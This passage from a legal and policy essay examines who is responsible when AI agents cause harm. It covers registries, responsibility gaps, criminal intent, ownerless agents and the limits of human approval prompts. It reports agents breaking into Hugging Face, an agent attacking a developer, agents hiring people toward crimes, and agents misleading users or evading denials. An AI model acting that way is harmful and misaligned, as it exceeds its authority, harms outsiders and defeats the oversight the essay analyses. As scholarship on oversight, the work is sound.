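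Organisations can also name someone without a public register. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agentic AI that advises organisations to allocate responsibility for an agent among people before they deploy it. The framework is voluntary. It may help a well-run company organise itself, but it gives no new legal claim to someone outside the company who is harmed.

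#### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act in the US Senate on 21 July 2026. Its main purpose is to promote competition. Large online platforms would have to let people use an AI agent to shop or manage accounts, on the same terms as if they did so themselves. In return, the FTC would keep a registry of trusted agents, and an agent would have to show websites that it had valid authorisation, according to *AI AGENT Act*, a summary of the bill from Warner's office.

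Under the registration system described by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, companies that provide agents would have to register before their products could use the platforms' special interfaces. They would have to act with care, follow the user's instructions and keep auditable real-time records. The FTC could remove a company that broke these duties, and a certificate from a recognised body would create a presumption that the company complied. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would choose or develop technical standards for verifying an agent's identity, registration and actions, perhaps building on work by two other standards bodies, the Internet Engineering Task Force and the IEEE.

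The bill would leave mostly open who pays when an agent causes a loss. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it does not allocate losses among users, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent with valid credentials does something nobody authorised. It also would not settle when an agent can legally bind its user. The bill would do little for the photo shop, because the shop's agent works inside its own storage and does not visit a platform for a consumer. It might not have helped Shambaugh much either, since the registry would list an agent's provider and he was looking for the person running the agent. The bill was still before the Senate's commerce committee when the firm described it.

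### Cost and privacy

Registration costs money even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose every shop had to register its agent and pay for an annual audit, at 1,000 euros a year. If the audit led a shop that approves everything to add the morning check, its expected loss would fall from 6,000 euros to 600, and the audit would be well worth the price. A shop that already checks would pay the same 1,000 euros, though its expected loss was only 600. Having the vendor register the product once would cost less. If a thorough audit cost 100,000 euros a year, the vendor's thousand clients would pay 100 euros each.

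A sensible law would start with agents that can seriously harm outsiders, such as those that move money or control the only copies of other people's data. Cars can kill people, which justifies elaborate authorisations and licences. Most agents do nothing so dangerous, and a hobbyist whose agent sorts holiday photographs should not need a licence.

Operators also have good reasons to stay anonymous in public. Shambaugh had found clues to where MJ Rathbun's operator lived and kept them to himself because he did not want to start a witch hunt. A public register would have taken that choice away from him. But the register need not be public. Anyone can report a British car by its number plate, but the authorities disclose the keeper's name only to people with a proper reason to ask. An agent ID could work the same way, so that a website would see a number and a court could obtain the name. Somebody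 would have to guard the list, and a leak would expose every operator on it.

### Agents outside any register

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that anyone can install on their own machine. No vendor controls such an agent's access to the internet, so there is no vendor to insist on registration. Companies that sell access to models could ask who their customers are, but this operator switched between several of them, and a person who downloads an open model doesn't need a supplier. Operators who intend harm have a strong reason not to register, and a few agents may have no owner to register them.

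Britain's solution for cars is to make unregistered use an offence, which is practical because police can see when nobody is at the wheel. But an agent that works through an ordinary web browser can look just like its user, and Davis Wright Tremaine note that Warner's bill does not address such agents.

Websites can still partly enforce identification by refusing agents that carry no identifier, or by giving them fewer privileges. GitHub could, for example, let unregistered agents read code but not publish posts or propose changes. These limits would not stop a determined attacker, but they would probably stop a careless hobbyist, which MJ Rathbun's operator was by their own account.

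### Named people without real power

A company may meet a naming requirement by choosing someone who has no power to fix the problem, and even a powerful person can sign without much thought. In March 2012, five months before the accident, Knight's chief executive signed the certificate that the market access rule required. Because of a drafting error, the certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, and he did not notice. Eight senior employees had signed a report with a similar error. The SEC found that all of them had believed Knight was in compliance, which suggests that the signatures had become a formality.

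The Automated Vehicles Act contains some protection against this. The government may require a company to nominate an individual to be responsible for the safety information it supplies, but the individual must consent. If the company hides or falsifies the information, the nominee also commits the offence and faces up to five years in prison, unless they can prove they took all reasonable precautions. Other senior managers are guilty only if they agreed to the offence or connived in it. Anyone asked to take the role on those terms has good reason to demand access to the data, and to refuse if they don't get it.

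A nominee also needs the power to stop the system. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, lists accountability and the last-resort authority to halt a system among the few functions that should remain with people. It would be unfair to hold someone accountable without giving them that authority. If the photo shop had to name a person, it should name the owner, who can pay for a backup and cancel the vendor's contract. The employee who schedules the nightly job might seem the obvious choice, but may not be allowed to do either.

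## The view that sometimes nobody is responsible

Naming someone in advance ensures there is someone to question, but that person may have done nothing wrong. Suppose the photo shop set a rule against large deletions and kept a backup, the vendor tested its updates, and the developer trained the model as carefully as anyone knew how. An error none of them could have expected still gets past every precaution and destroys the albums. Some philosophers believe that harms like this will become more common as machines learn for themselves. They call such a case a responsibility gap, meaning that it seems someone should be blamed for the harm, but nobody meets the conditions for blame.

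### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People are to blame for what a machine does only if they could know how it would behave and had control over it.
2. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control.
3. Therefore nobody is to blame for some of the harm that such machines do.

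With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer answers for defects and the operator for misuse. Matthias thought that machines that learn upset this arrangement, because no programmer wrote the rules they follow. Society could either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

The claim about learning machines fits current agents fairly well. Nobody wrote the rule the shop's agent uses to pick albums, and in an unattended run nobody sees its choice before the software acts on it. But a vendor with a thousand shops can predict about ten wrong deletion requests a year, even though it can't predict which ones will be wrong. Much of the later debate is about whether knowing roughly how many errors to expect is enough for blame.

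### Weapons, many hands and the wish to punish

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that attacks people it should have spared, and looked for somebody to hold responsible. The programmer may have warned the army that the weapon could make mistakes, and the commanding officer did not choose the target. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow also assumed that a war is fought justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, a premise Matthias did not need. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

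Sparrow compared the weapon to a child soldier, who acts too independently for a commander to control but is too young to be fully responsible. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce also compared autonomous AI to a child, but reached nearly the opposite result for English civil law, where a careless adult is usually liable for what a child does. Sparrow's premise about war does not apply to the photo shop, because people accept that property is sometimes lost by accident.

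Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) describes a different difficulty, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson had named "the problem of many hands". Large computer systems are the work of many people, and several small failures can add up to a serious harm even though no one person did enough wrong to deserve the blame for it. At the photo shop, a tester at the developer might skip an unusual date format, a programmer at the vendor might ignore a warning, and a shop employee might put off the backup. Each of them had enough knowledge and control to prevent the loss, and with good records an investigator could give each a share of the blame. In Matthias's case perfect records would not help, because there would be no failure to find. The problem of many hands can also arise with entirely predictable software.

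People who suffer harm tend to look for someone who deserves punishment. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher expected them to do this even when a robot caused the harm and neither the robot nor anyone connected with it deserved punishment. He warned that this could weaken trust in the law or lead people to punish a scapegoat. Paying each of the shop's customers 150 euros would not remove those risks. The employee who scheduled the nightly job would be an easy target, even if the owner had chosen all the settings.

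### Is there really a gap?

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp dispute this view in *The Risk of Autonomous Machines* (2023). They argue that some harms from machines are blameless, so no blame is missing, and that for the rest, people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame because they should have kept the risk acceptable. They reject Matthias's claim that blame requires knowledge and control of the machine's behaviour at the time. A drunk driver, for example, may have no real control of the car at the moment of the crash but is still to blame for choosing to get into it.

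The reply works particularly well for unattended runs, because somebody has to set them up. An owner who skips the prompts and goes to bed cannot stop a deletion overnight, but could have done much to prevent it while setting up the run. The reply works less well for someone who could not have known that the earlier choice was dangerous.

If everyone was careful, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would call the loss of the albums a blameless accident. Defenders of a responsibility gap must then explain why the loss calls for blame when a lightning strike on the storage centre would not. One answer is that the agent selected the albums, and a clerk who chose as badly would probably be to blame. That may explain why the loss feels like a wrong, as Danaher would expect, but it doesn't show that anybody did wrong.

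In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs argues that people who believe in responsibility gaps must specify when one arises, and that no plausible restriction makes this clear. He is challenging the inference that nobody is to blame for what a machine does if the machine is unpredictable. He then argues that even if there are gaps, neither their likely consequences nor the rules of just war give much reason to worry about them. This second argument may be compatible with Matthias's conclusion, but it removes Sparrow's reason for a ban.

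Daniel Tigard objects in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that responsibility has several forms. Drawing on the philosopher David Shoemaker, he separates attributability (whether an act reflects on someone's character), answerability (whether others can ask them to justify it) and accountability (whether others may hold it against them). Knowledge and control may be necessary for one form but not for all of them. So a photo shop that took every care can still owe its customers an explanation. It still owes them one if neither the shop nor the vendor can find out why the agent listed those albums, but the customers will then learn very little.

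Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci take gaps more seriously. Their *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) distinguishes:

- a culpability gap, where nobody is to blame;
- a moral accountability gap, where people cannot explain what they did with the system;
- a public accountability gap, where citizens cannot get an explanation from the institutions that use it;
- an active responsibility gap, where the people who should prevent harm don't know that this is their job or are unable to do it.

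They accept that blame requires some control but deny that learning machines are necessarily beyond human control. They propose designing the whole system of people and software for what they call meaningful human control. This requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people concerned, and at least one person involved in its design or use to understand both what it can do and their own responsibility for it.

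The photo shop would fail the first condition if its agent ignored that a customer had opened an album the week before. It would fail the second if it and the vendor each assumed that the other kept a backup. Neither condition clearly requires anyone to be awake during the run, so an operator can do much of the work of meeting them beforehand. After a loss, though, the theory can only identify what the parties should have arranged.

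*Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, proposes that a person of sufficiently high rank could agree beforehand to be responsible for whatever an autonomous weapon did, even if nothing but that agreement connected them to the act. This bases responsibility on consent instead of knowledge and control. A promise can create a duty to explain, resign or pay, but it is harder to see how it could make someone deserve blame for an event that they neither caused nor could have prevented. The person would also have to actually make the promise, which they don't do when an employer fills in a line in a settings file for the whole staff.

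Victims can be compensated without anyone being blamed. Since 1974 New Zealand has paid people injured in accidents from a public scheme without first determining who was at fault. The scheme covers personal injury and would not pay for photographs, but a legislature could set up a similar one for data. Someone who makes this reply can accept Matthias's premises and conclusion, and reject only the claim that victims must go unpaid when nobody is to blame.

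### Moral gaps and legal gaps

A gap in blame and a gap in liability can occur separately. If the shop's agent was defective, the EU directive may require the vendor to pay even though everybody took care. If a programmer at the vendor knew of a serious fault and kept quiet, the programmer would clearly be to blame, but the customers' negligence claim might still fail because they could not prove what caused their loss.

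A legislature can close a gap in liability by deciding who pays, but it cannot make someone deserve blame. Matthias thought his argument threatened both moral and legal responsibility. It is much weaker against civil law, which has long made people pay for some harms without proof of fault. The argument applies more directly to criminal law, because punishment for a serious crime normally requires a guilty state of mind.

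### Crimes that require intent

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) quotes an article in which the law professor Gabriel Weil wrote that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had done this, but that the law treats it "very differently, at least for now" when an agent does it. Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm similarly told the Senate that accounts of the incident would read "like a criminal indictment" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

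Ohm's substitution is a good way to find this kind of legal gap. A gap exists if a human would have committed a crime by doing what the machine did, but nobody is guilty because a machine did it. The photo shop has no such gap, because a night clerk who had permission to delete files and chose the wrong ones by mistake would be careless at worst, and nobody would expect a prosecution.

The intent requirement in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, fits neither the people nor the agents. According to Justice Department guidance that Johnson quotes, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The agents may have pursued the break-in deliberately in some sense, but they are not legal persons. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*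 (Tucker, 2026) quotes Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, who thinks the agents' intentions would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". It also reports that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, wanted to concentrate on people who create such models in order to commit crimes.

A ruling by the federal appeals court for the western states points to the same conclusion. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose agent shops on Amazon's website for users. In August 2026 the court lifted an order against the agent. It reasoned that the hacking law applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer and that the agent is "a tool, not a person", as Ravia and Hammer (2026) explain in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Shopping Agent*. On this reading a person does the accessing, and the hard part is working out which person, according to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit*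 (2026). The case was civil and at an early stage, and Perplexity's users had asked for the shopping, so the ruling does not settle what happens when nobody asked for the break-in.

Robert Morris was convicted under the same law after his self-copying program disabled a large part of the early internet in 1988. An appeals court held that it was enough that he meant the program to enter computers he had no permission to use, even though he had not meant to do the damage. No one has shown that any human at OpenAI had even the intention to enter computers without permission.

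#### Would recklessness be enough?

The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) sees a way round the problem. It argues that a company could be exposed to liability under a part of the Act with a recklessness standard if it disabled a model's safeguards and left the model connected to outside networks. But the recklessness in that offence concerns the damage, and the access that led to the damage must still be intentional.

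Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company to have such an incident could plausibly plead ignorance, and that any repetition would be at least "knowing". This stretches the word, because a company that has read about earlier break-ins is aware of the risk that its agents might do the same but doesn't yet know that an agent is entering a particular computer without permission. Repeated incidents should make recklessness or negligence easier to prove, but they help less in proving an offence that requires knowledge of the access itself.

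Just Security, a law and policy journal, concludes that unpredictability arguably shields developers from any offence that requires them to act knowingly or wilfully. This is close to Matthias's argument, except that a legislature could change the offence.

#### The agent that hires people

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers agents that commit crimes by hiring people through online labour platforms. Agents can already advertise jobs on the website RentAHuman. In February 2026, an agent used it to look for someone to meet its user outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. The people an agent hires may not know they are contributing to a crime. For example, an agent could hire one person to copy a key and another to collect a parcel, and neither would have reason to suspect a burglary.

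Krook describes three situations. In the first, a user sets a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime to reach it, so the user did not intend the crime. In the second, the user is anonymous and nobody can establish what they intended. In the third, a user orders a crime, but several agents and hired workers each carry out part of it, making it a case of many hands. This last user is the easiest to deal with in law because they plainly had a criminal purpose, though investigators may struggle to connect the order with the act. The real gap in intent is in the first situation, which most resembles an ordinary unattended run.

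A person is guilty of helping or encouraging a crime only if they also had intent. In R v Chail (2023), a man told a chatbot companion that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and the chatbot encouraged him. Krook thinks that a human who had written the same messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The judge did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable and did not dwell on its maker's liability.

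Krook would make users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and would create offences for knowingly bypassing an AI system's guardrails. Developers would face strict liability for public harm and systemic risks. Strict liability for users seems harsh, because criminal law mostly reserves it for lesser, regulatory offences, and a shopkeeper shouldn't get a serious conviction for an agent's crime if reasonable care would not have prevented it. An offence of bypassing guardrails would be fairer, but it would need careful drafting to distinguish tricking a model into ignoring its safety training from using a documented setting recommended in the product's own error message.

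### Agents with no owner to be found

An agent may seem to have no owner only because nobody can identify the owner, as with the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh. The Hugging Face case also began this way. According to Free Systems' *The Agents are Escaping*, Hugging Face disclosed the breach without knowing whose agents had carried it out, and OpenAI came forward ten days later. The newsletter predicts a future case in which the agents do not come from a major AI company. Registration might help in these cases.

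In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI system that earns enough money to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm, with nobody left to hold accountable. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026) argues that corporate liability does not cover agents with no owner, and calls for an "AI credit system".

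Such agents should be rarer than this suggests, because the law seldom leaves property without an owner. Suppose the photo shop's owner runs the business in her own name and dies in February, and her bank card keeps paying for the nightly clean-up. Her executors take charge of her property, including the shop's accounts. If she had no will and no relatives, English law would normally pass what was left to the Crown. The executors may not know that the agent exists, so they would hardly be to blame if it deleted the albums in the first week. They would be easier to blame if it did so in June, after customers had complained.

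An agent that earns enough to pay its own running costs is a harder case, because there would be no missed payment for a bank to notice, and the owner's heirs might never learn that the agent exists. Somebody still runs the servers it uses and could shut it down after identifying them. That would protect the victims from further harm, but they would have nobody to compensate them.

### Holding the agent itself liable

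One proposed answer is to let victims sue the agent. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. AI and legal experts strongly opposed the idea, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems should not have legal personality. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant set out the main objection in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). People could use a robot with legal personality to avoid liability while keeping the profits.

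#### Arresting software like a ship

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, try to avoid the question of whether AI is really a person. They describe personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate, so an agent might face sanctions without having a vote or any claim to be conscious. The agent would need an "address", such as an entry in a register or a cryptographic identity, so others could find it and enforce its obligations.

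Leibo and colleagues take maritime law as their model. A shipowner may be in another country or hidden behind a chain of companies, so courts can arrest the ship itself. If the owner doesn't appear and pay, the court can sell the ship and give the proceeds to the claimants. They suggest that a court could similarly seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software.

The comparison holds in one respect, since a court can arrest a ship without anyone believing that it is conscious. But a ship is in one place, while an agent can leave copies of itself on other machines, so arresting one copy may stop nothing. A ship is also usually worth a lot of money, and most agents own nothing that a court could sell. The photo shop's agent, for example, has no bank account, its software belongs to the vendor, and its model belongs to the developer. The proposal could work for the self-supporting agent, which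 must have money to run, if a court can reach that money.

#### Companies run by AI

Arbel and colleagues propose a more elaborate form of legal personality in *How to Count AIs*. An "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, would be a company owned by identifiable humans and run by AI agents. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court under its own name. Each official act would carry a digital certificate linking it to the A-corp and so to its owners. The AI manager could also use certificates to give other agents limited powers.

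The authors want the A-corp to respond to penalties as well as pay them. Whatever an agent's goals are, it needs money and computing power to pursue them. The agents in charge of an A-corp would therefore guard its assets, share control only with agents that had the same goals, and take precautions against lawsuits. A-corps that did this badly would run out of money. The authors expect that, over time, the surviving A-corps would behave like single actors with stable aims, and that fines would deter them even if none of their agents cared about the law.

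This theory is about agents much more independent than the one at the photo shop, which has no savings to protect and no plans beyond the night's work, so fining it would be pointless. The authors also consider the objections that AI systems might behave well only until they are strong enough to stop, and that humans might gradually lose power to wealthy A-corps. Letting agents accumulate property so that they can be punished does seem risky.

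The scheme has a more practical weakness. An agent that wants to make a contract has a reason to present its certificate, because the contract needs legal recognition. But an agent can break into a computer or delete an album without presenting anything, and the victims would still have to discover which A-corp it worked for. The scheme also requires a human owner, so it would not cover a truly ownerless agent. Dealing with these cases would depend mostly on registration, with enforcement against unregistered agents.

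#### How much money would the agent need?

A right to sue an agent is worth only as much as the agent can pay. Suppose the photo shop moved its clean-up agent into an A-corp with 20,000 euros. After the deletion, each of the 4,000 customers would get 5 euros towards a loss of 150. Under Arbel and colleagues' proposal, the owner could still be responsible if it could reasonably have prevented the harm, but the customers would have to prove that, much as they would without the A-corp.

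The law could instead require a bond, a sum that someone sets aside before the agent begins work. A bond covering the albums in full would be 600,000 euros. If setting that money aside cost 5 per cent a year, the shop would pay 30,000 euros a year to cover an expected loss of 6,000. An insurer might charge 7,500 for the same protection, so insurance is the better choice for an ordinary business.

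When an agent's owner might disappear, a bond makes more sense than insurance, because the bond would outlast the owner, while an insurance policy lapses when the premiums stop. American coal companies must post a bond before they start mining, so that there is money to restore the land if the company fails. A similar rule could bar hosting companies from running a self-supporting agent until somebody had posted a bond, though hosts in other countries might not cooperate.

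#### Duties without assets

The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* describes a smaller change. If the law gave agents duties, a court could find that an agent had broken one and make the person or company behind the agent pay, as an employer pays for an employee's wrong. This would remove the obstacle to vicarious liability that the UK taskforce found in English law. It would also answer Weil's complaint about the difference between an agent and an employee, at least for civil claims.

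The agent would need no money of its own, and its owner would gain no protection from liability. The photo shop's customers could argue that the agent had deleted the albums carelessly, as they could with a night clerk, without having to find a careless human. A court would have to decide what counts as reasonable care for software, and a careful shop might have to pay for a mistake it could not have prevented. The self-supporting agent would remain a problem because it has no employer to sue.

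## What human approval adds when someone is there

Supporters of the operator view blame the photo shop for running its agent with nobody to ask. Supporters of the makers view argue that training and product design matter more when no person can stop a harmful step. Both arguments assume that a person would have made a difference. If an employee awake at three in the morning would have clicked "yes" without looking, a prompt would have added little protection.

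### Four things an approval can contribute

The person may know something the agent doesn't. An employee might remember that a customer phoned that week about a wedding album the agent has listed as an abandoned upload.

The pause for approval also gives a person the chance to stop the agent. Even an employee who knows nothing about the albums can refuse because the list looks too long. But a refusal applies only to the action on the screen. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, raises the question of what "deny" means if the agent can reach the same result another way.

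An approval can also authorize a risk, because someone has to decide that the shop will take it. The person at the keyboard may not have the authority to make that decision. The owner does, but only over the shop's own interests, so approving a deletion does not waive the customers' claims.

Finally, when a person approves a request, others can question them later. The shop's customers can ask what the request looked like and why it seemed safe.

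*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the "human in the loop" partly to aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm, and partly to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises the action. The person answering an approval prompt has to do both, and is usually the user, who wants the task finished.

An operator can arrange much of this before an unattended run by limiting what the agent may do, having the software enforce those limits, and naming someone to answer for the result. But nobody can know in advance what a particular list of albums will contain, because the list doesn't exist yet. So the dispute is mostly about whether a person who saw the list would notice that it was wrong.

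### How often people say yes

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported an earlier figure from the company of 93 per cent. Many users see few prompts or none. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses permissions, and by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt.

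A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. At the photo shop, even a perfect reviewer would approve 999 of every thousand requests. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely than routine commands. But they may also reject plans as a matter of taste, and few people have a preference about a routine command.

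Experienced users seem to watch the agent instead of approving each step. They let it run for longer but interrupt it more often, as Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* explains. According to a summary of the same Anthropic study on jc-aiwiki, the use of full automatic approval rises from about 20 per cent among new users to over 40 per cent among the most experienced, while the interruption rate rises from 5 to about 9 per cent. This is a reasonable way to supervise an agent but, like approving each step, it requires somebody to be there.

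### What people catch

Approval rates can't show how many bad requests people miss, so researchers have planted some.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The company published the study to explain why it was making that check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than an owner would be.

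*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people with no professional software background as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to allow or deny every action.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 80 volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copied the raw invoice rows into a file with a harmless-sounding name and then asked to send it. The recipient was on the approved list, so a reviewer could spot the problem only by knowing where the file came from. The volunteers used one of four screens, which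 ranged from a short description of the action to a display that linked it to the earlier steps that mattered.

| Reviewers | How common bad requests were | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1,053 testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, 34 people who decided every action | 7 in 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, 20 people, short description | Half | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, 20 people, original instruction and full log | Half | 67.5% |
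| Hossain and colleagues, 20 people, linked evidence | Half | 75.8% |

Yan's figure is not a pure error rate, because one of the seven extra actions was buying travel insurance for 12 dollars, and a user who approved it may have wanted the insurance. That user would have been exercising authority, even if nobody had asked the assistant to buy anything. The action most similar to the photo shop's was permanently deleting an old work timesheet, which 12 of the 34 people approved.

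A second group in Yan's study wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When they were then asked about an extra action, they approved it two times in three. Their overall blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who decided on each action as it came up. In an unattended run, the effect of an "ask" rule would depend on what the product does when nobody answers.

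People did worst in the study where bad requests were rarest. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that rarity was the cause, but there is good evidence elsewhere that people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) that people looking for objects in images missed 7 per cent of them when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Wrong requests at the photo shop are rarer still, at one in a thousand.

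These catch rates could decide an English court case in which the customers must show that a person awake to read the request would probably have noticed the mistake. A rate of 75.8 per cent would be enough to show that, but 13.6 per cent is far too low. The difference matters less to the shop's budget, because a morning check pays for itself if it catches one wrong request in thirty. Even 13.6 per cent is well above that, although six wrong requests in seven would still get through.

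### Why people stop looking

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* gave similar reasons for abandoning review, including time pressure and too much information.

Habits from one kind of dialog can also carry over to another. For *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell showed 80,000 users of a privacy tool different versions of a consent dialog. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Someone who has clicked through hundreds of harmless prompts may click through a dangerous one because it looks the same.

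Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of checking for oneself. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it with students in a simulated flying task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). All the students had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that warned them of events. Students with the aid missed about four in ten of the events it failed to flag, while those without it missed almost none. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that the bias affects both experts and beginners, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Telling the shop's staff to pay attention is therefore a weak precaution.

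Some approval prompts give the reviewer little information to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some cases involved both. For example, a prompt might show the command `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever is in the script.

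Human oversight is even harder when the agent itself is misleading. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6 per cent of 303 participants noticed that an attacker had turned their agent against them.

### The person who absorbs the blame

A reviewer who can't catch much may still take the blame. Madeleine Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

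One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Much of the blame still fell on the operators who misread the situation.

The shop's employee could end up in the same position. Suppose a prompt lists several thousand file names, the employee approves it after twenty seconds, and the albums disappear. The owner can then say that a human approved the deletion. In English law this might help the customers, because the shop is vicariously liable for a careless employee but not for an AI agent. But if the prompt gave the employee no way to see the mistake, the employee was probably not careless, and the approval only gives the owner someone to blame without helping the customers.

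Ben Green makes a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that requiring oversight makes flawed algorithms look acceptable, so governments adopt systems they should have rejected. Before an agency could rely on human oversight, Green would require it to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The same test would suit a vendor that advertises its approval prompt as a safety feature.

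#### When review works

Neither Elish nor Green shows that review must fail. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt recorded more than 25 million browser warnings in *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's, but 70 per cent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. So people do heed some warnings, and how often they do depends heavily on the warning's design and type.

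Better information also helped in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. People given linked evidence approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests as those given a short description, but they typically took 33 seconds rather than 16 and refused slightly more harmless requests. Most of the improvement came from showing people the exact details of the action, the original instruction and the history. It is uncertain whether linking the evidence helped further, because the adjusted estimate is also consistent with no benefit.

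Fewer, better-timed checks are also easier for the people supervising. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and corrected their mistakes. Checks at selected points cut the time per task by 13.54 per cent compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The study measured time and preference, so it can't show whether people caught more errors.

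A morning review at the photo shop would have several of these advantages. The employee would see only ten requests a year, with half an hour for each, and could open the albums. But wrong requests would also be rare. About two in three people who did this job for forty years would never see one, and none of these experiments tested errors that rare.

No group in the table caught nine wrong requests in ten, so the earlier assumption that this review would do so looks optimistic. If it caught three in four, the shop's remaining expected loss would be 1,500 euros a year instead of 600. The vendor's holding area for deleted files would then be worth its 1,000 euros, although it cost too much to add when the review was assumed to catch nine in ten.

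### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Some qualify because they are used in one of eight areas listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and essential services, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains. Others are products that EU safety law already covers, or safety components of those products.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended, requires the provider, usually the vendor, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to monitor the system, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The oversight measures must suit the risks and the system's level of autonomy.

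Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the operator to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An operator could therefore break the law by assigning nobody to use the stop button, even if the vendor had fulfilled its own duty by building a good one.

Neither duty applies yet, because amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The photo shop will be unaffected, because Annex III does not list tidying albums.

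#### Can an unattended run comply?

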